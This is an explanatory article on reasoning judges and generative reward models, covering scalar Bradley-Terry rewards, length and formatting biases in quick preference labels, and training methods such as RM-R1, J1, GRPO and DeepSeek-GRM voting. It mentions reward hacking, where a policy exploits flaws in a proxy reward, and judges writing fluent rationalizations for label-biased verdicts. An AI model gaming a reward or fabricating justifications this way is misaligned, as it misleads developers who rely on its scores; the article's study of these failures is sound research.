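# Reasoning judges and generative reward models: whether thinking before scoring gets past quick human ratings

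## What is a reasoning judge, and what does it learn from?

A reasoning judge is a large language model that writes an analysis of an answer before it scores the answer or picks the better of two. Developers use these judges to compare models, to check whether a new version improves on the last, and to provide the reward for training another model. Judges learn much of what counts as a good answer from examples in which someone marked one of two answers as better. People often make these choices quickly, and the evidence is mixed on how much the choices reflect quality and how much they reflect length, layout or tone. A judge that reasons before it decides might be less swayed by those features, but it might also learn to write plausible justifications for preferring them.

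### Why developers train models against a judge

After pre-training on large amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

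For some tasks, a short program can score the work by running unit tests on code or comparing the last line of a math solution with the known result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why alternatives to such checkers are needed and survey them in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A checker requires a problem with an accessible correct answer, which a letter of condolence or a meeting summary doesn't have, and it often returns only pass or fail at the end of a long piece of work.

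So developers show annotators a prompt with two answers and ask them to mark the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model then scores the policy's answers to new prompts, more of them than any group of annotators could handle. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some teams replace the annotators with another language model, which costs less but introduces that model's biases.

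*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the reward as a proxy for the true answer. With human feedback, the label is a proxy for the answer's quality, and the reward model is a proxy for the label. A policy can exploit flaws in either proxy to raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Scalar models

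The simpler kind of reward model is the scalar reward model. It reads a prompt and one answer and outputs one number, r, with no explanation. The link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, its probability is about 88%, and if it scores 2 points lower, about 12%. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) write the same model as a ratio, e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the sigmoid.

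Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the model incurs a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 4.5 means nothing on its own. The reasons people had for their choices don't affect it either. If the longer answer won in most pairs, a model can lower its penalty by adding a little to r for each extra sentence, even if the annotators chose those answers for other reasons.

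*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a scalar model with 8 billion parameters misjudging answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which explained that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47. A third answer, which kept the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

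Purely as an illustration, the formula gives the correct answer about a 46% chance of being preferred over the long wrong one, and a barely better than even chance against the short wrong one. A developer who saw only the scores could not tell that a physics error had gone unnoticed, because the number 4.66 does not show why it was given.

### Judges that write

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads the prompt and the answers, produces text, and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. An ordinary chat model prompted to say which answer is better counts as one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RM-R1* that the text such models produce is often superficial, and they reserve the name "reasoning reward model" for those that work through a long analysis first. "Reasoning judge" is a slightly wider term that also covers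 an off-the-shelf model with no further training that is prompted to analyze before it decides.

Chen and colleagues instruct their own judge to first sort the question into one of two types. If the question needs math, code, domain knowledge or several steps of inference, the judge solves it itself and then compares both answers with its solution. If the question is open conversation, the judge writes criteria for that question, weights them and justifies the weights, and then goes through the two answers, quoting or paraphrasing them. Either way, it finishes by choosing A or B.

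Suppose such a judge received the correct answer about the cat and the longer wrong one. Under these instructions, it would probably put accuracy high on its list and then have to write something about what each answer claims. If the underlying model knows the difference between superposition and entanglement, that knowledge can show up in its written analysis, which it then reads when it produces its final letter. A scalar model may have the same knowledge in its weights, but it has no intermediate step in which to use it. But the judge's analysis could just as well focus on how the longer answer "provides more context", and the wrong answer would win again.

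Chen and colleagues give an example of both possibilities. The question was "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Answer A listed eleven symptoms without explaining them. Answer B introduced the disease, explained seven symptoms in a sentence or two each, and advised anyone worried to see a healthcare provider. A judge trained with reinforcement learning, without first imitating a stronger model's analyses, wrote that A was comprehensive and clearly organized, and picked A. The fully trained RM-R1 judge gave accuracy a weight of 40%, wrote that A included symptoms such as vision loss that are "not typical" of the disease, and picked B, the answer labeled as better.

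Chen and colleagues think this judge assessed content rather than presentation, as the first judge had, but the example is weaker evidence for that than they suggest. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so the objection about vision loss is medically doubtful. B is also the longer answer, so a judge that simply preferred length would have picked it too. The verdict matched the label, but we can't tell from the written reasons why the judge chose B.

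Judges also differ in whether they score one answer alone (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) finds the same division in test sets, whose annotations are mostly either scores or choices. Scalar models learn from pairs but score answers one at a time, while RM-R1 uses pairs for both. A pairwise judge doesn't have to keep an absolute scale consistent across prompts, but the order of the answers may influence its choice. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, who built a test set for judges, therefore run every pair twice with the answers swapped, and count a judge as wrong if it doesn't pick the same answer both times. A pointwise score can be used directly as a training reward, while a pairwise verdict requires a second answer to compare against.

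Generative judges use more computation than scalar ones. A scalar model reads the answer once, while RM-R1 may write up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) before giving its verdict as a letter.

### What quick ratings reward

Quick ratings are preference labels that people give after a short look, without checking the answers in depth. Identifying what they miss requires some idea of what makes one answer better than another. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an answer should first follow the instruction, then be factually and logically correct, and that style should count only after that. If the question is the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" therefore ranks above the true but irrelevant "1+1=2".

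Tan and colleagues argue that crowd annotators judge instruction-following and style well enough but struggle to judge correctness on hard problems, and that under time pressure they choose whichever answer seems more plausible or is longer. The researchers give this as their reason for building their test set, but do not measure it there. A surface feature is a property, such as length, formatting, tone or position, that can sway a rating without making the answer better.

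The most recent measurement of judging time is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 51 practicing lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and showed them pairs of AI-written legal documents for 30 realistic tasks. The researchers had prompted one model to write each document at an excellent, good or intermediate level, so they knew which document in each pair was supposed to be better. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and picked the higher-level document 66.9% of the time. When they instead scored each document against a detailed list of criteria, they took a median of 4.73 minutes, and their scores put the higher-level document ahead only 54.2% of the time.

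But the better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker documents to make them longer than the better ones, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing is associated with length. The researchers reasonably warn against calling all of this bias, since a thorough legal memo may need the extra pages to deal with edge cases. The lawyers' skill is therefore hard to assess, because the 66% may combine real attention to thoroughness with a habit of trusting the longer document.

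The effect of length looks smaller in other data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest tendency for the chosen answer to be longer, and finds that length alone cannot separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The chosen answers also expressed slightly more joy and affection, and the rejected ones slightly more anger. The smaller and larger length effects can both be real, because length may explain little across pairs that differ in many ways and still decide many of the pairs in which the rater has little else to go on.

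The evidence on formatting is clearer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection used to train several well-known reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

In a controlled test, they then had a language model rewrite answers to have more of one feature while keeping the rest as constant as it could, and three paid annotators judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. The annotators favored the list versions about as often as the reward models did, but on vagueness and jargon the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Averaged over five features, the correlation between a feature and the human choice was slightly negative (−0.12), while the correlation with a reward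 model's choice was clearly positive (+0.36). Training can thus turn a small bias in the labels into a large one, and curating the data does not easily correct it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, and some newer models, whose makers had curated the data against a preference for long answers, now favored concise wrong ones.

Only some of the Skywork labels that Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as human preferences came from people. Chen and colleagues drew on the same collection to train RM-R1, and they list 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, which people rated, and almost 32,000 from Magpie, a family of datasets that language models generated. They also added 8,000 code pairs, made by planting bugs in working programs, and 10,000 pairs of math solutions. Quick human ratings are therefore only part of what a reasoning judge learns from, and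 the other data has surface features of its own. Chen and colleagues removed a subset, about 30% of Skywork, in which every rejected answer contained a marker that opens a chat turn and no accepted answer did. A model could have matched all of those labels by checking only for the marker.

### What the test sets count as right

Researchers usually grade a judge by label accuracy, the share of test pairs on which its verdict matches the label. How useful this measure is depends on where the labels came from. A judge that favors lists as people do will score well on labels that record people's choices. When the labels record which answer is correct, that preference doesn't help, and it lowers accuracy whenever the wrong answer has the lists.

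The table lists the datasets researchers use most in this work. The seventh, HelpSteer3, is a collection of human preference labels that Nvidia released in 2025.

| Test set | Contents | What the labels rest on | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts, two answers each | Mostly checked: correct against buggy code, proper against improper refusals, hand-verified chat preferences | *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) |
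| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four | Checked correctness, by programs, manual review or agreement between two language models | Malik and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 pairs, each in three styles | Checked correctness, by unit tests, known answers or human verification | Liu and colleagues |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, math and code | Checked correctness | Tan and colleagues |
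| PPE | 18,593 prompts | Two parts, one on human preference and one on correctness | Malik and colleagues |
| RMB | 25,845 instances from 49 everyday scenarios | Preference, as agreement with people or with an AI judge | Malik and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 | Preference pairs | Human preference | Nvidia |

Some checks are more reliable than others. Running a unit test shows definitively whether code passes it. For factual questions in RewardBench 2, two language models independently judged an answer accurate and the researchers spot-checked the results, so errors common to both models would pass into the labels. RM-Bench can also test whether style sways a judge. It includes every correct and every wrong answer in concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown-formatted versions, so a tester can give the wrong answer the more attractive style and see whether the judge still rejects it.

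Label accuracy is also an imperfect guide to a judge's usefulness in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top models of 2024, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers trained a policy on the reward.

### Two hypotheses about thinking

One hypothesis is that thinking lets a judge find quality that the quick raters missed. A rater with two minutes does not rework a proof or trace a bug, but a judge with several thousand tokens can solve the problem itself and then look for where an answer departs from its solution. If so, the judge's knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, and the raters' labels only have to be right often enough to teach it to use that knowledge. It would then score answers differently from quick raters when they are wrong, even though it was trained on their labels.

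The other is that thinking only supplies reasons for the verdict the quick raters would have given. Developers commonly use outcome-only training, which rewards a judge when its verdict matches the label and ignores its analysis. If the labels favor lists, the judge is rewarded for picking the list and can justify the choice with a fluent paragraph about clarity and organization. The judge that preferred the bare list of sickle-cell symptoms, and called it comprehensive and well organized, is at least consistent with this.

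If the first hypothesis is right, a reasoning judge should beat a scalar model trained on the same labels on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, with the largest gains where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. Changing what the analysis finds should also change the verdict. If the second is right, the gain should appear mainly on test sets that record human preference, and one could often guess the verdict from how the two answers look, before the judge writes anything. Which hypothesis holds may also depend on the material, because a judge can recompute a sum but has much less to check in a letter of condolence.

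## How is a model trained to reason before it judges?

A chat model will analyze two answers if asked, so the simplest reasoning judge needs no further training. But Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) noted in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that such prompted judges usually predicted preference labels less accurately than scalar reward models. Researchers therefore looked for ways to use the labels to train a judge that writes analyses. This is harder than training a scalar model because a label records only which answer won and includes no example of a good analysis. Developers have to get analyses from another source or leave the judge to discover how to write them.

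### The methods of 2024

A Critique-out-Loud model writes a critique of one answer and then scores the answer. The model has two output layers on top of one network. The language layer writes the critique, and the reward layer computes the score r from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred over the other, as it does for a scalar model.

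Ankner and colleagues started from Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They had a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write critiques of answers, and fine-tuned the smaller models to imitate them. Each smaller model then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and these replaced the larger model's in the training data. The researchers then added the reward layer and trained with a penalty for errors in both preference prediction and critique writing, so that the model would not lose its ability to write.

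When the researchers skipped the replacement step and trained the reward layer on the 405B model's critiques, average accuracy on RewardBench dropped by 5.60 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. In use, a judge has only its own critiques, and a reward layer trained on better ones is poorly prepared for the judge's weaker ones.

With that step in place, the models beat ordinary scalar models by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. At 8B, skipping the step would have lost more points than the critiques added. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the scores to pick the best of sixteen answers, a rough stand-in for training a policy. The chosen answers' win rate against a stronger model rose by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. The training used no human ratings, because the 405B model also chose the preferred answer in each pair. It judged the win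 rates too, so those gains partly measure how well the smaller models learned to match its judgments.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) did without the reward layer. Their model, which they first described in 2024, writes a step-by-step check of a math solution and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes":

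score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, written check, question)

Any one check can contain a mistake, so the model writes 32 of them, and Zhang and colleagues average the resulting probabilities. The labels come from the known answers to the problems, not from people's preferences.

In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He gets Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both. The solution priced the two bundled services at $8 in total, resulting in a saving of $42. The correct figures are $16 and $34. A scalar verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier wrote that the bundle should cost $16, and its averaged score was 0.0015.

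Without a verifier, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of a set of grade-school problems on a single attempt. When a 9B generative verifier picked the best of several Gemini attempts, the figure rose to 93.4%. On harder competition problems it rose from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school ones. The generative verifier did as well on the competition problems with about 5 candidate solutions as a scalar verifier did with 32. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that answers yes or no without writing anything first. It performed about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the generative verifier's advantage over the scalar one seems to come from the written check.

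Both of these methods need a supply of written analyses to imitate. Mahan, Phung and colleagues avoided that in *Generative Reward Models* (October 2024). They have the judge write several judgments of each labeled pair, use the label to tell good judgments from bad ones, fine-tune the judge on this output, and repeat. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the methods that use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred of two outputs for the same prompt more probable relative to the other. Mahan and colleagues' judge roughly matched scalar models on data like its training data and did better on unfamiliar kinds of task.

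Reinforcement learning has largely replaced these methods. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Critique-out-Loud scored 82.8 on RewardBench, while their own 7B judge, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 85.2. Imitation, as used by Zhang and colleagues, now serves mostly as a warm-up stage. A judge fine-tuned on sampled judgments changes during each round but learns from judgments an earlier version wrote. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling new judgments at every step.

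### RM-R1's first stage: imitating stronger judges

RM-R1 prompts the judge to solve reasoning questions itself before comparing the answers, and to write criteria first for chat questions. Chen and colleagues argue that the quality of a math answer depends almost entirely on correctness, so a worked solution is more useful there than a list of criteria. A polite reply to an upset customer has no solution to work out, so the judge needs to decide what matters before it compares replies.

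A model can follow these instructions badly, so Chen and colleagues first gave their model examples to imitate. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge labeled pairs with the same prompt. About 25% of its analyses reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions. For each of these errors, they gave OpenAI's o3 model the question, Claude's analysis and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a new analysis reaching that verdict. They used Claude first because it handled easy tasks and safety questions well, whereas o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

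This produced about 8,700 analyses, roughly 12% of the training data. The judge, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, learned to reproduce them token by token in a single pass. The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. The judge wrote its own analyses and received +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise. Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus for keeping the required format, but it made no significant difference because the judge had already learned the format in the imitation stage.

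### One step of GRPO

The reinforcement learning method in RM-R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from earlier work on math reasoning. Older methods train a separate model to predict how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO instead has the judge write several judgments of the same pair and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The result is the judgment's advantage:

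advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Chen and colleagues sample seven judgments per pair, but suppose that the judge writes eight. The label says that answer B is better, five judgments choose B, and three choose A. The rewards are then five +1s and three −1s, and their mean is (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct judgment and 1.5625 for each wrong one. These average 0.9375 over the eight judgments, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 0.968. So the advantages are:

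correct judgments: (1 − 0.25) / 0.968 = +0.77

wrong judgments: (−1 − 0.25) / 0.968 = −1.29

The update raises the probability of every token in the five correct judgments and lowers the probability of every token in the three wrong ones. To keep the step small, GRPO uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In RM-R1's settings, raising this ratio above 1.2 for a token in a correct judgment, or lowering it below 0.8 for a token in a wrong one, does not further increase the quantity that training maximizes. For instance, if a token in a correct judgment goes from a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, its ratio is 1.1 and it contributes 1.1 × 0.77 = 0.85 to that quantity. If it goes to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3, but GRPO counts it as 1.2, so the contribution is 0.93. A small penalty also keeps the judge close to its version at the start of this stage.

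The size of the advantages depends on how many of the eight judgments were correct:

| Correct judgments out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | 0.75 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

The judge learns nothing from a pair it always gets right. The rarer verdict in a group gets the strongest push. This helps when the label is right, because a judge that reaches the correct verdict once in eight tries will quickly learn to reach it more often. But suppose a hurried rater wrongly preferred answer B, while seven of the eight judgments find a real error in B and choose A. The one judgment that missed the error then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each.

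The reward depends only on the final letter. Suppose the judge compares two answers to the Schrödinger's cat question, and the label favors the correct one. In one judgment, the judge might choose it because the other answer confuses superposition with entanglement, and in another because it is "clear and concise". Both judgments get +0.77, so the update reinforces the sentence about clarity as much as the sentence about physics.

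Over many pairs, training can still favor good analysis. A judge that picks clear, concise answers loses reward whenever such an answer is the wrong one, while a judge that checks the physics keeps earning it. But this only works if the analysis affects the verdict and the training data include enough pairs where the better answer looks worse and is still labeled as better.

### What RM-R1 gained

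RM-R1's headline results on RM-Bench, 91.8% accuracy on math and 74.1% on code, came from a version that was not trained on the 8,700 analyses. Chen and colleagues started with a 32B Qwen model that had already learned general reasoning from about 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and applied only the reinforcement learning stage. The version trained to imitate Claude and o3 started from an ordinary 32B Qwen chat model and scored lower on both math and code. The table compares both versions with the strongest scalar model in the paper's comparison and a chat model used with prompting alone.

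| Judge | RM-Bench math | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from the DeepSeek-distilled model | 91.8 | 74.1 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 69.8 |
| RM-R1 32B, from the chat model, with imitation | 80.2 | 66.8 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 65.6 | 56.8 | 70.9 | 95.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (prompted) | 73.9 | 63.7 | 75.2 | 88.2 | 56.5 |

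So a large part of the math result comes from the starting model's existing skill at math. This fits the idea that a judge draws on what it already knows, but it also means the judge's training deserves less credit than the headline result suggests. The ordinary version still beat the best earlier scores by 6.3 points on math and 3.1 points on code.

On RewardBench, the scalar model instead wins by about four points. RewardBench labels are also mostly based on checks, so the kind of label can't explain the reversal. The scalar model scored 99.1% on RewardBench's reasoning section but 56.8% on RM-Bench code, where guessing between two answers would score 50%. Both sets test correctness, so a gap that large suggests that the RewardBench pairs contain easier cues, though Chen and colleagues don't test this.

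They do test what each part of the training contributed, using the 32B chat model and RewardBench:

| Training | Chat | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted only | 95.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with written criteria | 93.0 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with the two routes | 92.3 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Imitation first, then all of the above | 95.3 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

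Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but in these results it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Imitation added 0.6 on average. It raised the chat score by 3 points, back to about the untrained model's level, and lowered the reasoning score by about 1. The chat section has only 358 pairs, so 3 points is about 11 verdicts. Imitation also made training steadier. A 14B judge's reward rose smoothly with imitation, but without it the judge wrote longer and longer analyses and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

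Another comparison comes closer to testing whether writing an analysis helps at all. Chen and colleagues trained the same 32B chat model on the same pairs to output only the verdict. It scored 90.9 on RewardBench, 75.4 on RM-Bench and 65.9 on RMB, and the full RM-R1 training beat it by 0.5, 3.7 and 7.1 points. The analysis therefore adds almost nothing on RewardBench, a moderate amount on RM-Bench and the most on RMB. This doesn't fit the expectation that thinking helps mainly where there is something to check, because RMB's labels record preferences, not correctness. Writing the analysis does seem to matter on RMB, where a judge trained only to imitate analyses, with no reinforcement learning, scored 72.0, while a verdict-only judge trained on the same 9,000 or so pairs scored 66.9.

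Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train beyond imitation. Suppose a judge could rely on a robust feature, such as accuracy, or a trivial one, such as length. If the two disagree in 10% of good judgments and 40% of bad ones, and half of all judgments are bad, they disagree in 25% of cases overall. An imitation set contains only the good judgments, so the judge sees the features disagree just 10% of the time and has little chance to learn which to trust. In reinforcement learning, the judge also makes bad judgments and loses reward for them. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the features disagree more often in bad judgments. It also assumes that the reward favors the robust feature, which depends on the labels.

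### J1: making pairs whose better answer is known

Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge, J1, without human ratings. They built 22,000 training pairs so that they knew in advance which answer should win.

About 5,000 pairs use problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers. A model writes several solutions to each problem, and one that doesn't reach the right result is used as the rejected answer. The other 17,000 pairs use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which have no single right answer. For these, a language model slightly alters the user's request and answers the altered version, and that answer is used as the rejected one. For example, if a user asked for a vegetarian dinner for four on a small budget, the altered request might leave out the budget. The answer to it could be as long, fluent and well formatted as a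 good answer to the original, but it would include expensive ingredients.

This removes the rater's haste from the labels, since nobody rates the answers. But it also narrows what "better" means. The rejected chat answers are worse because they respond to a slightly different request, so J1 gets a lot of training in spotting answers that miss part of an instruction, but less in telling a deep answer from a shallow one when both do what the user asked. Some labels are probably also wrong, since an answer to the altered request may suit the original just as well.

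Training uses GRPO with five sampled judgments per prompt, a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and no imitation stage. Every pair appears in both orders within the same batch, so the researchers can also try a stricter reward, given only if the judge is right in both orders. They also train a pointwise version on the same pairs, which scores each answer alone from 0 to 10. Both judgments receive the reward if the better answer gets the higher score.

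Whitehouse and colleagues found that their 8B judge did slightly worse when wrong verdicts were penalized instead of just earning no reward. The drop was clearest on FollowBenchEval, a test of instructions with several constraints, where accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0%. With the GRPO formula that Chen and colleagues use, the penalty should have no effect. If five of eight judgments are correct, rewards of 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, which gives advantages of +0.77 and −1.29, the same as with the penalty. Unless Whitehouse and colleagues implemented GRPO differently, the drop is probably mostly noise between training runs, and FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs. Differences of a few points between variants of the same judge therefore don't mean much.

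The gains over the starting model are much larger than that. The table compares Llama-3.3-70B before training, J1 at the same size, and EvalPlanner, an earlier judge. Several of the same researchers trained EvalPlanner on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders.

| Test set | Before training | EvalPlanner 70B (DPO) | J1 70B (GRPO) |
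|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

Reinforcement learning beat DPO on five of the six sets at this size, though by less than a point on two of them. The gap was larger for the 8B judges, whose overall accuracy on PPE was 59.8% with GRPO and 54.1% with DPO. The first two rows are the most relevant to what thinking adds. Training J1 to reason raised its agreement with correct answers by about 7 points and its agreement with people's choices by less than half a point. That is roughly what one would expect if reasoning helps J1 detect quality that raters overlook, but J1 also had no chance to learn people's tastes, because it was not trained on their choices.

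Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learns to set out criteria, write a reference answer, compare the two answers with it and with each other, and go back to check whether an answer is correct. Its analyses settled at around 500 tokens, far below RM-R1's limit of 8,192. All of these behaviors except the rechecking are in the prompt, which calls for evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, "when helpful, a reference answer". Training therefore seems to have made the judge better at following instructions it already had. A second prompt, with instructions to write an evaluation plan and then execute it, gave similar accuracy.

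### Other judges trained with reinforcement learning

Several groups arrived at much the same method in the first half of 2025. JudgeLRM, by Nuo Chen and colleagues, also uses reinforcement learning to train a reasoning judge. In a comparison by the separate RM-R1 team, it scored 75.2 on RewardBench, 64.7 on RM-Bench and 53.1 on RMB. Even the 7B RM-R1 that started from a chat model did better, with 85.2, 70.2 and 66.4. *Reward Reasoning Model*, published by Guo, Chi and colleagues at Microsoft in May 2025, starts from models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It then rewards only the verdict and gives the judge no written judgments to copy. This is close to the method used for the RM-R1 version with the 91.8% math score. DeepSeek-GRM and Think-RM belong to the same family but are of interest mainly for how much computation they spend on each verdict.

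### Analyses written with the answer in view

Developers who use an imitation stage have to decide whether the writer of the analyses sees the labeled verdict. In the main text of their paper, Chen and colleagues describe asking a stronger model to justify why the labeled answer won, which would mean that every analysis came from a model that knew the verdict. In their appendix, however, Claude judged the pairs without the label. Only o3 knew the right verdict, and it rewrote the quarter of the analyses that Claude got wrong. If that share holds for the final set, o3 wrote about 2,200 of the 8,700 analyses.

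The label also affected the other three-quarters, because an analysis stayed in the set unchanged only if its verdict matched the label. That is a weak filter when there are two options, since a judge that guesses will be right half of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with their verifier. They report that when a model checks solutions, many of the checks that end in the right yes or no are still poor.

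To fix this, they showed Gemini 1.0 Pro, which wrote the checks, a reference solution with the correct answer, then discarded any checks that still reached the wrong verdict. This also revealed the answer, but it let Gemini compare the two solutions step by step and find where they diverged. The verifier trained to imitate these checks never saw a reference solution, so it had to learn to find the wrong step without one.

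o3 received Claude's analysis and the right verdict. On a math problem, it could work out the solution and see where Claude had gone wrong. But Claude's errors were mostly on harder chat questions, where the verdict gives no hint of why the labeled answer won. There, o3 may have worked out the real reason, or it may have picked some difference that favored the labeled answer and called it decisive. If a rater had chosen an answer because it was longer, a capable writer could easily write a paragraph about its thoroughness. So the analyses most likely to be rationalizations were on the questions where readers are least able to check them. A judge that imitates these analyses gets more practice at arguing for a verdict than at reaching one.

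It isn't clear how much harm this does. In the RM-R1 experiments, imitation changed average accuracy by only 0.6 points, and J1 does well without it. But neither accuracy nor a reward that depends only on the verdict shows whether a judge found the reason or made it up. The reinforcement learning stage therefore has no direct way to correct a bad habit picked up from imitation. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares several newer methods that also train on the reasons people gave for their choices.

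## What does more thinking at judging time buy?

A scalar reward model gives an answer the same score every time it runs. A reasoning judge can vary the content and length of its analysis between runs, so a developer can use more computation on a verdict after training has ended. The judge can write many short judgments of the same answers, which the developer combines by voting, or it can write a single, much longer analysis. Voting only adds more short analyses of the kind the judge would write anyway, while a long analysis gives it room to solve the problem, check a claim or change its verdict.

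### Many short judgments

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge designed with voting in mind and built on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. The judge reads a prompt together with any number of answers. It writes a list of principles, which are the criteria it selects for that prompt, then critiques each answer against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

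The researchers settled on principles after a small experiment. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles before judging hard chat pairs from RewardBench, its accuracy barely changed (75.9%, against 76.1% without them). When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%, and an untrained Gemma-2 improved from 59.1% to 68.0%. Good criteria can evidently influence a verdict, but the researchers apparently chose the principles using the labels of the same pairs they tested on, so some principles may have contained hints about the answers.

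DeepSeek-GRM's training had an imitation stage and a reinforcement learning stage, like RM-R1's. In the first, a larger DeepSeek model judged each labeled item three times. Liu and colleagues threw out judgments that contradicted the label, and dropped items that all three judgments got right because they were too easy. They also collected one judgment per item from a model that could see the label. Some of these judgments took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, but leaving out the whole set lowered the judge's average score from 68.8 to 68.0. The second stage was GRPO on 237,000 items, with a reward of +1 if the labeled answer got the highest score outright and −1 otherwise.

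Liu and colleagues have DeepSeek-GRM vote by judging the same answers up to 32 times and adding up the scores. Suppose it judged the Schrödinger's cat answers three times. Twice, it might choose clarity and completeness as its principles and give the long wrong answer a 7 and the correct one a 6. Once, it might choose accuracy, detect the physics error, and score them 5 and 9. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer, but the sums are 19 for the wrong answer and 21 for the correct one. Summing accounts for how strongly each judgment favors an answer, but one mistaken judgment with a large score gap can outweigh two correct ones with small gaps.

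Liu and colleagues also trained a filter, a scalar model that takes a principle list and critique and predicts whether the resulting verdict is right. With the filter, only the top-rated half of the judgments count toward the sum.

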